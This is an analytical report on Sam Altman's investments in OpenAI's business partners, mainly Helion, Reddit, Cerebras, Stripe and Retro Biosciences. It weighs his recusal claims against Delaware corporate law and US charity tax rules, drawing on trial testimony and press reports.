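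If the board knew about Altman's Reddit shares and still wanted him in the talks, that counts in his favour. But most people would not say that someone who negotiated a deal and left the approval to others had recused himself. "Independent approval" would be a more accurate name for what Altman described, and the difference matters whenever he says only that he recused himself.

Altman's authority over staff is harder to address. Employees who assess a supplier may know that their chief executive owns part of it, and this can affect them even if he says nothing. The House committee's letter cites a press report that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about a proposed investment in Helion because they feared their comments might end up in court. This suggests that the conflict discouraged frank discussion, but it does not show that Altman pressured anyone.

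His definition also applies only to individual deals. Altman acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did so while chairing Helion's board. General decisions about how much electricity OpenAI needs, and from what sources, can affect Helion's prospects even when no Helion contract is under discussion. He could hardly stay out of all those decisions and still run the company.

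### Delaware's rules for corporations

OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation are both Delaware corporations. Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law covers deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest, but has never banned them. Under the version in force before 2025, such an interest alone did not invalidate a deal if the company met one of several conditions. This protected the contract but did not by itself prevent a lawsuit accusing the officer of disloyalty.

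An amendment signed in March 2025 gave the officer much stronger protection. A court now cannot award damages or other remedies against an officer because he benefited from a deal or helped to bring it about, as long as the deal meets any one of these conditions:

- The board or one of its committees knows the material facts and approves the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, by a majority of the directors who have no interest in it.
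- Shareholders who have no interest in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

Under the first condition, directors must know the relevant facts, including any part the officer played in initiating, negotiating or approving the deal. Delaware law therefore accepts that an officer with a conflict may propose a partner and negotiate with it. Any part Altman took in the early stages of a deal, which his recusal did not cover, is not in itself evidence that he broke the law.

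The same wording complicates Altman's defence, because staying out of the final vote is not enough if the directors who voted did not know what he had done beforehand. His testimony shows that the board knew he had suggested Helion and that it wanted him in the Reddit talks. It is much less clear what directors knew about his role in OpenAI's dealings with the other companies on the list shown in court. If they knew too little, a deal could still qualify if it was fair, but someone would have to examine its terms.

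The approving directors must also have no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who does. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring raise this point in the *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, which reports that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that supplies OpenAI. It also notes that the board's chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, which has its own partnership with OpenAI.

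These overlaps do not rule out a valid approval. Most directors could still have voted on Cerebras if D'Angelo had declared his shares and abstained, and Brockman was not a director of the nonprofit at the time. Taylor's role at Sierra matters for deals with Sierra but does not automatically give him an interest in Helion or Cerebras. Because of the overlaps, the audit committee has to check the directors' investments as carefully as Altman's.

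### The stricter rules for charities

The law is stricter about conflicts of interest at charities than at ordinary companies. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains that directors of a tax-exempt charity cannot take a share of its earnings, whereas directors of an ordinary company can profit as shareholders. Two sections of the US Internal Revenue Code enforce this restriction by taxing insiders who violate it.

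Section 4958 taxes "excess benefit transactions" at public charities, in which an insider receives more from the charity than he gives in return. The insider owes 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if he does not correct the transaction in time. The test is mainly whether the price was fair. If a charity buys something from its president for what it is worth, there is no excess benefit, even if the negotiations were awkward.

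Treasury regulations presume that a price is fair if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. The person with the conflict may answer their questions but must stay out of the debate and the vote. This is close to the recusal Altman described, but the presumption also requires data on comparable prices.

A company also counts as an insider if insiders hold more than 35% of its voting power. Altman confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of Helion. If his voting power matches his ownership stake, Helion falls just below the threshold. Section 4958 could still apply to Helion deals because it covers benefits that reach an insider indirectly, but a case would be harder to establish.

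Section 4941 is stricter and applies only to private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one family or company. It taxes most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders as self-dealing, even on fair terms. OpenAI's nonprofit is not a private foundation, according to its 2024 return, and a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes the OpenAI Foundation as "not private" after the restructuring. This near-total ban therefore does not apply to Altman, so critics who accuse him of self-dealing are using the word in its everyday sense.

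On its 2024 tax return, the nonprofit reported no excess benefit transactions and no business deals above the filing thresholds with its officers or with companies in which they held more than 35%. Those answers cover only the charity, which had one employee and spent $7.8 million that year, nearly all of it on grants. OpenAI's commercial contracts went through its operating companies, so the return is poor evidence about the deals in dispute.

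### Which rules applied to which part of OpenAI

OpenAI's business operated through a partnership and later through limited liability companies until it became a corporation in October 2025. Delaware regulates these forms under separate laws.

| Part of OpenAI | Period | Main rules on deals with insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | Since 2015 | Delaware corporation law and section 4958; for 2024 and 2025, filings and reports indicate that section 4941 did not apply |
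| For-profit subsidiaries | 2019 to October 2025 | Delaware partnership and company law, together with the subsidiaries' own agreements |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Since 28 October 2025 | Delaware corporation law, including the amended section 144 |

OpenAI made its Reddit deal and its first Helion agreement in 2024, under its older structure. Delaware law allows the founding agreement of a partnership or limited liability company to reduce or remove the duties its managers would normally owe, so Altman's duties to the subsidiaries in 2024 depend partly on their founding agreements. He still owed duties to the nonprofit as its president and, from March 2024, again as a director.

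The 2025 amendment also covers a corporation's subsidiaries. It applies to deals made before the amendment, except in lawsuits already under way by 17 February 2025. Altman could probably rely on it in a new case about the 2024 agreements, and it clearly applies to OpenAI Group's later dealings with Helion and Cerebras.

It is less certain how far the charity rules apply to the present company. The section 4958 regulations cover benefits a charity provides through a corporation it controls, which means owning more than half of the stock by vote or by value. The foundation's 26% stake is too small by value, but its power to choose the company's directors, which OpenAI attributes to special voting rights, might count as a majority of the votes. If so, an overpriced company contract with an insider could be an excess benefit from the charity. There appears to be no public ruling on this for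 OpenAI.

The foundation would lose money from a bad deal in either case. If OpenAI Group overpaid a supplier by $100 million, a 26% owner would bear about $26 million of the loss. Nearly all of the foundation's $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 was in OpenAI Group shares or rights to them.

### Are disclosure and independent approval enough?

Altman's defenders are right that disclosure followed by independent approval is the standard remedy for conflicts of interest. Delaware law protects deals that go through this process, and tax regulations offer favorable treatment for a similar one. Some overlap is also hard to avoid because OpenAI buys energy, chips, data and software on a large scale and Altman has invested in hundreds of startups. A ban on dealing with any of those startups could make OpenAI lose a good supplier.

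But this remedy works best when conflicts are occasional. To limit conflicts, the boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in company shares. OpenAI did neither with Altman, so its audit committee has to handle a steady series of conflicts, including some in the areas where he spends much of his time.

Directors may also find it hard to refuse Altman because most members of the previous board lost their seats after firing him. That is a reason to want more proof of the present directors' independence than an assurance that they approved a deal, though it doesn't show that they have been lenient.

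Critics are right to object to the policy's secrecy, because without the text nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Altman's version of recusal is what the policy requires or an exception to it. But an unpublished policy may still be strict, and publishing it would not prove that anyone had followed it. The audit committee's records would be more useful, since they should show what Altman disclosed and when, who voted on each deal, and whether OpenAI compared the terms with those of other suppliers. OpenAI could publish a summary of this information without revealing prices.

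### Changes since May 2026

Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, and he left Helion's board in March 2026, before the trial. Leaving the board ended his duty as a director to act in Helion's interest, but he kept his Helion shares and so still had a financial conflict. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he stepped down so that Helion and OpenAI could explore future partnerships.

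The known changes since the trial have been to OpenAI's board. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the foundation and the company in July. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the foundation's board in September. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a director who sat only on the foundation's board, so his appointment was not a response to the testimony about Altman's investments. Of the foundation's 11 directors, only Christiano and Zico Kolter do not also sit on the company's board. The new members could add disinterested votes on Altman's deals, depending on their own investments.

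As of early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published its conflict policy. There were also no reports that Altman had sold his remaining stakes in OpenAI's business partners or put them in a blind trust, in which an independent manager controls the assets without telling the owner what they are. A blind trust would do little to resolve a conflict of interest over a holding like Helion, because Altman would know that the trust originally held the shares, and a large stake in a private company is hard to sell quickly or quietly.

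Altman has shown more interest in the other half of the problem, his lack of OpenAI shares. In an interview Vanity Fair published in October, he called declining them a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

Owning shares in OpenAI would give Altman a strong reason to care about its overall value, but it would not remove his financial interest in a supplier. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million and Helion's value rose by the same amount, Altman's third of Helion would gain about $33 million. If he also owned 1% of OpenAI, worth about $8.5 billion at the $852 billion valuation, he would lose only $1 million on those shares.

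## Helion, the fusion company in which Altman owns about a third

Helion Energy makes up most of the value of Altman's holdings in OpenAI's business partners. He chaired its board for about 11 years and ran OpenAI for most of that time. OpenAI has signed two agreements on buying electricity from Helion in the future. According to The Wall Street Journal, Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, but OpenAI declined. Musk's lawyers cited his ties to Helion to argue that he had used his position at OpenAI to raise the value of his own investments.

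### What Helion has built

David Kirtley, now Helion's chief executive, and three colleagues founded the company in 2013. Helion, based in Everett, Washington, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun. Most competitors plan to use the heat from fusion to make steam that turns a turbine. Helion's machines fire pulses of plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, into each other and squeeze them with magnets. The fusion reactions change the plasma's magnetic field, which drives a current through coils around the machine. Kirtley believes that doing without a turbine makes the machines smaller and quicker to develop, according to *Sam Altman’s fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature* (Blum, 2026).

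Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, has run on deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. In February 2026 the company announced that it had reached 150 million degrees Celsius, well above the 100 million that Blum gives as the minimum for commercial fusion. A power plant must also produce more electricity than it consumes, which the industry calls net electricity. Helion once expected Polaris to demonstrate this as soon as 2024. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company has since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". The new goal requires only that some of the fusion energy become electricity. Helion explained that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, although fusion developers commonly use the term.

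The company has a history of optimistic forecasts. In 2014 Kirtley said it could have a fusion reactor running in three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Helion's first power plant, Orion, is under construction in Malaga, Washington. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy its electricity, starting in 2028. When Helion announced the temperature record, it had not yet begun to assemble Orion's reactor. In the summer of 2026, Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of that year. Full power would not come before 2029 or 2030.

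Some physicists doubt that the design can work. Neuhauser describes a paper by Timothée Nicolas, who calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Another physicist, Karl Lackner, challenged Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion answers that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the ions cool. A published measurement of how much electricity Polaris uses and recovers would be the best test of these claims, but Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do.

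### Altman's investments and his years as chairman

Altman testified that he was friends with Helion's founders and first invested in 2015, but The Wall Street Journal dates his shareholding to 2014. Y Combinator put $1 million into Helion in July 2014, according to Business Insider. Altman may have held an interest through the incubator before he invested his own money, which could explain the difference.

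Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI. Kirtley told Blum that Altman's role was to focus on the long-term vision, and that Altman often asked how the company could move faster. In November 2021 Altman contributed $375 million of a $500 million funding round, his largest personal investment. He later called Helion "more than an investment to me" and said he had spent a lot of time on it.

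The size of Altman's stake stayed private for years. Both he and Helion declined to disclose it when Bloomberg asked in July 2024, according to Energy Connects' *Altman’s $3.7 Billion Fusion Startup Leaves Scientists Puzzled*. The court exhibit in May 2026 valued the stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025.

Altman also took part in Helion's next funding round. Helion (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had raised $425 million at a valuation of about $5.4 billion, including the new money. The new investors included a fund belonging to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. The Journal reported that Altman had asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, and that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally.

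Helion's announcement confirms that SoftBank invested, but the account of Altman's request comes from the Journal. If he made the request, SoftBank may have felt some pressure to please the head of a company it was eager to buy into, or Son may simply have liked the investment. OpenAI's usual safeguards would have been of little use because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal, so its board had nothing to approve and Altman had no vote to recuse himself from.

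### From the 2022 request to the first agreement

In late 2022, Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and told the directors it would be a good deal. Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who was then a director, testified about a proposal for a large energy supply agreement. This was probably the idea Altman had raised, since she left the board in 2023. Local News Matters reports that she called the proposal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

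Zilis said this was one of several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour. But she also said that he and Greg Brockman, who also had a financial interest in Helion, had disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote on approval. Given her ties to Musk, she had no obvious reason to invent a detail that helped Altman, so her testimony suggests that the directors knew about this conflict, even if they lacked information about his other investments. She objected more strongly to the deal itself, because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale.

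Brockman's interest in Helion made independent approval of the deal harder to arrange. OpenAI's chief executive and president both stood to gain if Helion did well, so the employees assessing the deal could not get a disinterested opinion from either of them.

The Journal reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Helion were negotiating and that Altman had recused himself, according to Axios (2024). At the time, Helion expected its new prototype to produce electricity before the end of the year. OpenAI signed its first agreement with Helion in 2024. Altman testified that he did not sign it and that he was "recused from it on both sides", meaning as Helion's chairman and as OpenAI's chief executive.

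Altman described the agreement as "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future. As of his testimony in May 2026, OpenAI had never bought or received electricity from Helion, which had no revenue and no working power plant.

### The proposal that OpenAI invest $500 million

In April 2026 the Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI buy shares in Helion, which would have been a much larger commitment than reserving electricity. The round was to raise $1 billion, with roughly $500 million from OpenAI, at a valuation of about $35 billion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises the Journal's findings. That was more than six times Helion's previous valuation. The company was reportedly running low on cash and behind on its promised technical breakthrough.

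Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some employees stayed out of the internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared litigation. Their fear was reasonable, since Musk was already suing over OpenAI's conversion and the company's internal messages later became trial exhibits.

Altman was reportedly recused from the formal decisions on Helion while he was pushing for the investment. This fits the narrow definition of recusal he gave in court, but it left him free to suggest a deal that could earn him billions of dollars.

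The court exhibit allows an estimate of the possible gain. A $1.65 billion stake in a company worth $5.4 billion is about 31%. At a $35 billion valuation, the same percentage would be worth about $10.7 billion, or roughly $9 billion more.

The calculation assumes that the exhibit's estimate of fair market value matches the share price in the January 2025 round, which may not be exactly true. It also ignores dilution, the fall in an existing owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion and Altman's stake about $10.4 billion, for a gain of about $8.7 billion. The gain would be smaller still if Helion had issued other shares in the meantime, for example to employees.

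OpenAI's $500 million would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion. Altman's gain would have been much larger than that investment because investors value a private company by applying the price of its newest shares to all the others. An overpriced share purchase could therefore have raised the stated value of every share he owned, while an overpriced supply contract would only have brought Helion extra revenue. But OpenAI could not have set that value alone, because other investors would have had to provide the remaining $500 million at the same price.

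The $9 billion would also have existed only on paper. Helion's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and Altman could probably not have sold a third of the company at the price investors had paid for a few per cent of it. If Orion failed, most of the value could disappear before he sold anything. But the Journal has reported that Altman pays for other investments with a JPMorgan line of credit, using startup shares as collateral. If the collateral includes Helion shares, a higher valuation might allow him to borrow more without selling any.

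OpenAI turned the proposal down. The refusal is probably the best evidence that its controls can work, because people inside the company rejected a large investment that its chief executive wanted. It would be stronger if OpenAI had said who made the decision and why. The audit committee might have objected to the conflict of interest, or OpenAI might have wanted the cash for computing power.

### The March 2026 agreement and the case for buying power early

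On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%, and that they were discussing 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. A person familiar with the talks said that Altman had recused himself from them and left Helion's board. Helion confirmed the same day that he had left the board, but did not confirm the talks. It told GeekWire that it "has not announced any new customer agreements" beyond those with Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor.

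Altman later testified that he knew of a second agreement in March but was not familiar with its details. The Journal described it as a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. Under such a right, OpenAI could buy the power if Helion produced it but would not have to.

The quantities are enormous for a company that has never sold electricity. Helion expects each reactor to generate about 50 megawatts, so it would need roughly 100 reactors to meet the 2030 target, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, and about 1,000 to meet the 2035 target. Those totals assume that OpenAI would take all the electricity. If OpenAI were still entitled to only 12.5% in 2030, Helion would need 800 reactors to supply it with 5 gigawatts. The 2030 target is not realistic, because Helion now expects its first plant to reach full power in 2029 at the earliest.

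OpenAI still has a reasonable business case for an early agreement. Its data centres need very large amounts of electricity, and if it waits until fusion works, competitors may already have reserved the first plants. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a rival of Helion. Microsoft signed its contract with Helion a year before OpenAI reached its first agreement, although Microsoft already had ties to Altman as OpenAI's largest outside investor. If OpenAI pays only for electricity that Helion delivers, it risks very little. It is not public whether OpenAI also paid for the option or promised anything else in return.

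The option could be valuable to Helion long before any power plant runs. The Journal reported that Helion cited the contract in conversations with potential investors. Each $1 billion increase in Helion's valuation adds about $300 million to Altman's stake on paper, so an agreement that cost OpenAI almost nothing could have made him much richer.

It is hard to know how much OpenAI's signature influenced investors. Altman's defenders could fairly point out that a fusion company with a working reactor would easily find customers, and that the main uncertainty about Helion is whether its reactor will work. On that question, OpenAI's signature should matter little to investors who have hired physicists to check, though it might matter more to those who assume OpenAI has already done so.

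### The June 2026 funding round

Without OpenAI's money, Helion reportedly reduced its fundraising target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. On 4 June, however, Helion (2026) announced a $465 million round led by Thrive Capital, at a post-money valuation of $15.5 billion. New investors included Ford's executive chairman, Bill Ford, and the investment firm Lux Capital, and SoftBank invested again. The announcement does not name Altman as a participant.

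If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, his stake is now worth about $4.6 billion, which is 31% of the roughly $15 billion left for the older shares after subtracting the new money from the valuation. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a polemical Chinese article based partly on a Journal investigation published that June, gives a lower figure of at least $4.1 billion. Shares that Helion issued to employees or other investors could account for the difference.

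| | Valuation of Helion | Estimated value of Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, at the valuation from January 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion (court exhibit) |
| Proposed round with OpenAI, which did not happen | About $35 billion | $10.4 billion to $10.7 billion |
| June 2026 round | $15.5 billion | About $4.6 billion |

Altman therefore gained roughly $3 billion on paper within weeks of the trial, and the value the jury saw for his Helion stake is out of date.

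Other investors paid less than half as much per share in June as OpenAI would have paid under the proposal it rejected. If OpenAI had invested $500 million at the proposed price, its shares would have been worth about $220 million at the June valuation. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's refusal may have lowered what others were willing to pay, but it suggests that the employees who objected had a point about the price as well as the technology.

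On the other hand, the June round supports Altman's belief that Helion had become far more valuable, since the company's valuation nearly tripled without any investment from OpenAI. Thrive, which led the round, is also a major investor in OpenAI, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. But several of the other investors had no such obvious connection and invested at the same price.

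Helion added $35 million in September, bringing its funding round to $500 million (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, 2026). In October it signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $175 million to develop semiconductors for its fusion equipment. In return, the government would receive a non-voting stake, which Helion prices at the June valuation (EconoTimes, *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*, 2026). The award still needed a final agreement. At the June valuation, the government would own about 1.1% of Helion, and Altman's percentage would fall slightly.

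### Altman's and Helion's replies, and the strength of the evidence

Altman testified that he disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate, The Mendocino Voice reported. A Helion spokesperson supported his account, calling him a longtime champion of the company and telling GeekWire that he had "recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI".

These replies are reasonably convincing about the final decisions on the supply agreements, but less so about the proposed investment, because Altman is accused of suggesting it. If he did so before he left Helion's board in March, he had a duty to help Helion raise money on good terms while he was also responsible for OpenAI's spending.

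The main facts about Altman's stake and the supply agreements are well established. The court exhibit shows what his shares were worth, and he testified about the late-2022 request, the two agreements and the absence of any deliveries. Helion announced the 2025 and 2026 funding rounds. But the $500 million proposal, the $35 billion valuation and the employees' fears come from the Journal's reporting, much of it based on unnamed sources. The House Oversight Committee repeated these claims in its letter to Altman, citing the Journal and adding no evidence of its own.

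In April, the Journal's sources expected Thrive to lead a Helion funding round at a valuation of $15 billion, and seven weeks later Thrive led one at $15.5 billion. This suggests that at least some of the sources knew Helion's plans well, but it does not confirm what Altman proposed inside OpenAI.

The size of the March agreement is less certain than its existence. Axios and the Journal both reported 50 gigawatts, but they may have relied on the same people. The contract would show how much electricity OpenAI can buy and what it gave in return. The most useful evidence about the $500 million proposal would be whatever Altman sent to OpenAI's board or staff, especially if it shows who suggested the $35 billion valuation.

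## Reddit, Cerebras, Stripe and the other companies on the list shown in court

On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The list gave the fair market value of Altman's holdings in them on 31 December 2025. Helion, a fusion company of which Altman owns about a third, made up most of the value. Reuters gave values for three others and reported that he had sold his shares in a fifth, the discussion site Reddit.

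| Company | Altman's stake on 31 December 2025 | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | About $1.65 billion | Agreements that let OpenAI buy fusion power in future |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | Financial services |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | OpenAI's computing resources support its work |
| Cerebras, AI chips | $3.2 million | Sells computing power to OpenAI |
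| Reddit | None; already sold | Supplies its users' posts to OpenAI, and receives AI features and advertising |

The descriptions of the Stripe and Retro relationships come from Analytics Drift (2026). The other four companies were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, which made an AI device; Software Applications, an AI software company; and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs. Reuters gave no values for these four.

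The four published values add up to about $2.54 billion, though they are usually described as "more than $2 billion." The total is nearly two-thirds of Forbes's estimate of Altman's fortune, while $2 billion would be about half. Helion accounts for 65% of the total and Stripe for 25%.

The list shows that Altman had invested in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, but not that he influenced the deals or that they made his shares more valuable. An accusation of self-dealing needs some evidence of both, and that evidence is much stronger for some of the companies than for others.

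### Reddit

Altman's connection with Reddit is older than OpenAI. He once sat on Reddit's board and was briefly its interim chief executive in 2014, according to Fortune (2024). When Reddit prepared its IPO in February 2024, he was its third-largest shareholder, with an 8.7% stake. In *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, Robison (2024) estimated that the stake could be worth $435 million. It was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public.

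Some of that money may have belonged to other people. Fortune (2024) reported before the listing that the 8.7% was spread across several entities affiliated with Altman, including venture capital funds, which usually have outside investors. Together, these entities owned more than twice as much of Reddit as Steve Huffman, its co-founder and chief executive.

OpenAI and Reddit announced their partnership on 16 May 2024, about two months after the listing. OpenAI gained access to a structured, real-time feed of Reddit posts for use in ChatGPT and new products. Reddit could build new features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became one of its advertising partners. GeekWire puts the data deal at $200 million. OpenAI had an ordinary business reason to want the deal, since it was also buying material from other publishers. It had signed agreements with the Financial Times in April and with the magazine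 publisher Dotdash Meredith earlier in May.

OpenAI (2024) disclosed at the end of the announcement that Altman was a Reddit shareholder, that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and that its "independent Board of Directors" had approved it. A reader would probably have concluded that Altman had stayed out of the deal. At the trial, Molo accused him of leading the negotiations, and Altman acknowledged taking part in them.

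Both accounts can be true, since Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, may have led the talks while Altman joined some of them. But Lightcap worked for Altman, and the disclosure left out what a Reddit shareholder would most want to know about OpenAI's side of the talks. Altman had also rejoined OpenAI's board two months earlier, so "independent" can only describe the directors who voted without him.

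Altman said that the deal came out of mediation and that there was a threat of legal action. Presumably Reddit had made the threat, over OpenAI's use of its posts. If so, this helps Altman in one respect, because OpenAI needed a settlement with Reddit whether or not he owned shares in it.

In another respect it makes his position worse, because two companies negotiating a partnership share many interests, but in a payment dispute each dollar one side saves is a dollar the other doesn't receive. Altman had no direct shares in OpenAI, yet he was negotiating for it against a company in which he and his funds had a stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The board had asked him to take part, but it could have obtained much of his knowledge by having him brief the negotiators beforehand.

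Reddit's publicly traded shares rose 11% in after-hours trading when the news came out, which took Altman's stake to around $750 million, according to TechSpot. That implies a paper gain of roughly $75 million, from about $675 million. Business Today reports that his OpenAI salary for 2024 was $66,000.

If the holding was still 8.7% of Reddit, the company's value rose by about $850 million on a deal worth $200 million. Investors may have taken the agreement as a sign that Reddit could keep selling its posts to AI companies, as it already did to Google. This matters for judging the safeguards, because most of Altman's gain came from the announcement, and he would have made it even at a fair price. If OpenAI had overpaid by $20 million, an 8.7% share of the excess would have been only about $1.7 million.

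Approval by disinterested directors can protect OpenAI from paying too much, but it doesn't prevent Altman from gaining when a deal raises Reddit's share price. His defenders can reasonably say that such a gain does no harm, because the rise cost OpenAI nothing. His critics can answer that someone who expects to profit from the announcement of any deal has a reason to want one on almost any terms. The best evidence on this point would be the mediation record and what the directors knew about the likely effect on his shares.

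The exhibit lists only what Altman owned on one day, so it doesn't show what he had already made from investments he had sold. Reddit adds nothing to the total of more than $2 billion because he had sold his stake by the end of 2025, even though it is the case in which he most clearly took part in negotiations.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes AI chips from whole discs of silicon, which other manufacturers cut into many processors. Each chip is 58 times the size of a leading Nvidia chip. Cerebras markets them mainly for inference, the running of a finished AI model to answer users' requests. Altman was an early investor and has held shares for nearly a decade, according to Wallstreetcn, so his decision to invest was not based on knowing that a contract was coming.

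Molo questioned him about OpenAI's computing deal with Cerebras, which Reuters valued at $10 billion. Under the December 2025 agreement, OpenAI is to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity, and Cerebras put the deal's value at more than $20 billion when it filed for its IPO in April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The $10 billion figure is probably an earlier estimate of the same contract. OpenAI can add another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030.

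The contract is worth about 40 times Cerebras' 2025 revenue of nearly $510 million. When Cerebras tried to go public in 2024, investors worried that so much of its revenue came from Abu Dhabi. According to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), the new contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business appeared to answer that concern. Cerebras then sold 30 million shares at $185 each under a prospectus dated 13 May, the day after Altman testified. Including the additional shares its banks could buy, the sale raised $6.4 billion, which Cerebras (2026) called the largest IPO ever by a semiconductor company.

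OpenAI's business therefore very likely raised the value of Altman's shares, but he had few of them. Wallstreetcn, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported in June that his stake had grown more than sixfold since December. That would make it worth at least $19 million, a gain of about $16 million, or about 0.4% of his estimated $4 billion fortune.

OpenAI gained far more than Altman did. Cerebras gave it warrants for up to 33.4 million shares, potentially about 10% of the company. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price. At Cerebras's IPO price, the shares would be worth nearly $6.2 billion, before subtracting what OpenAI must pay for them. OpenAI earned about a sixth of the warrants by agreeing to lend Cerebras $1 billion. Roughly another sixth depends on Cerebras maintaining a value of $40 billion. The rest presumably depends on how much computing OpenAI buys.

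These terms count against the idea that Altman sacrificed OpenAI's interests to help Cerebras. The shares attached to the loan alone were worth about $1 billion at the IPO price, as much as the loan. OpenAI probably would not have gotten such good terms if Altman had been secretly working for Cerebras. Issuing the shares would also reduce existing investors' percentage stakes in Cerebras, including Altman's.

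The warrants complicate his public role. Before Cerebras's IPO, Altman appeared in a promotional video for the company and called its product "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now", according to The Information. As OpenAI's chief executive, he had a legitimate reason to help, since a higher share price made OpenAI's warrants more valuable. He was also a customer and a shareholder. Prospective investors would have wanted to know all three facts before relying on his opinion.

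Altman's role in choosing Cerebras is harder to establish. A chief executive would very likely have some influence on a contract of this size, but Reuters did not report a specific answer to Molo's questions about his role.

### Why the size of a deal is a poor measure of the conflict

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is about 100 times as large as its deal with Reddit, but Altman's Reddit stake in May 2024 was about 200 times as large as his Cerebras stake at the end of 2025. He gained perhaps $75 million in an evening from the Reddit deal. Even if the Cerebras contract caused the entire rise in that company's value, he gained only about $16 million from it in six months.

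Altman's gain from a deal equals the fraction of the company he owns multiplied by the rise in the company's value that the deal causes. The contract price matters only because it may affect that rise. An option on electricity that does not yet exist can be worth more to him than a $20 billion computing deal if he owns a third of the electricity company and a tiny part of the computing company.

News reports that mention a $10 billion contract alongside Altman's name can therefore mislead readers about his personal incentive. But the size of the contract does measure how much OpenAI could lose by choosing the wrong supplier, so a board reviewing conflicts of interest would be sensible to examine Cerebras closely, even though Altman has much less to gain from it than from Helion.

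### Stripe and Retro Biosciences

Stripe is Altman's second most valuable holding on the list, and Musk's lawyers brought it up in court, according to Axios. His $633 million stake is a small share of the company, so his incentive there is weaker than its dollar value suggests. Quartz described him as an early investor and put Stripe's 2024 valuation at $65 billion. At that valuation, his stake would be slightly less than 1% of the company, and if Stripe has become more valuable since, his percentage is smaller.

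A deal between Stripe and OpenAI would have to add about $1 billion to Stripe's value for Altman to gain $10 million. The same increase at Helion would bring him about $300 million. Stripe was one of the most valuable startups in the United States before OpenAI became a large business, and it has many other customers. Having OpenAI as a customer could still help Stripe, but there is little reason to think Altman's fortune depends on it.

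Altman's stake in Stripe is probably the least troubling of the large holdings on the list. OpenAI sells subscriptions online and needs a company to handle its payments, and Stripe would be an obvious candidate. The published accounts of his cross-examination do not describe him playing any part in arranging OpenAI's business with Stripe.

Altman invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which aims to lengthen the average human lifespan by ten years. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he "took all my liquid net worth and put it into these two companies", meaning Retro and Helion. By the end of 2025 his Retro stake was worth $258 million, 43% more than the $180 million, although he may have invested more in the meantime.

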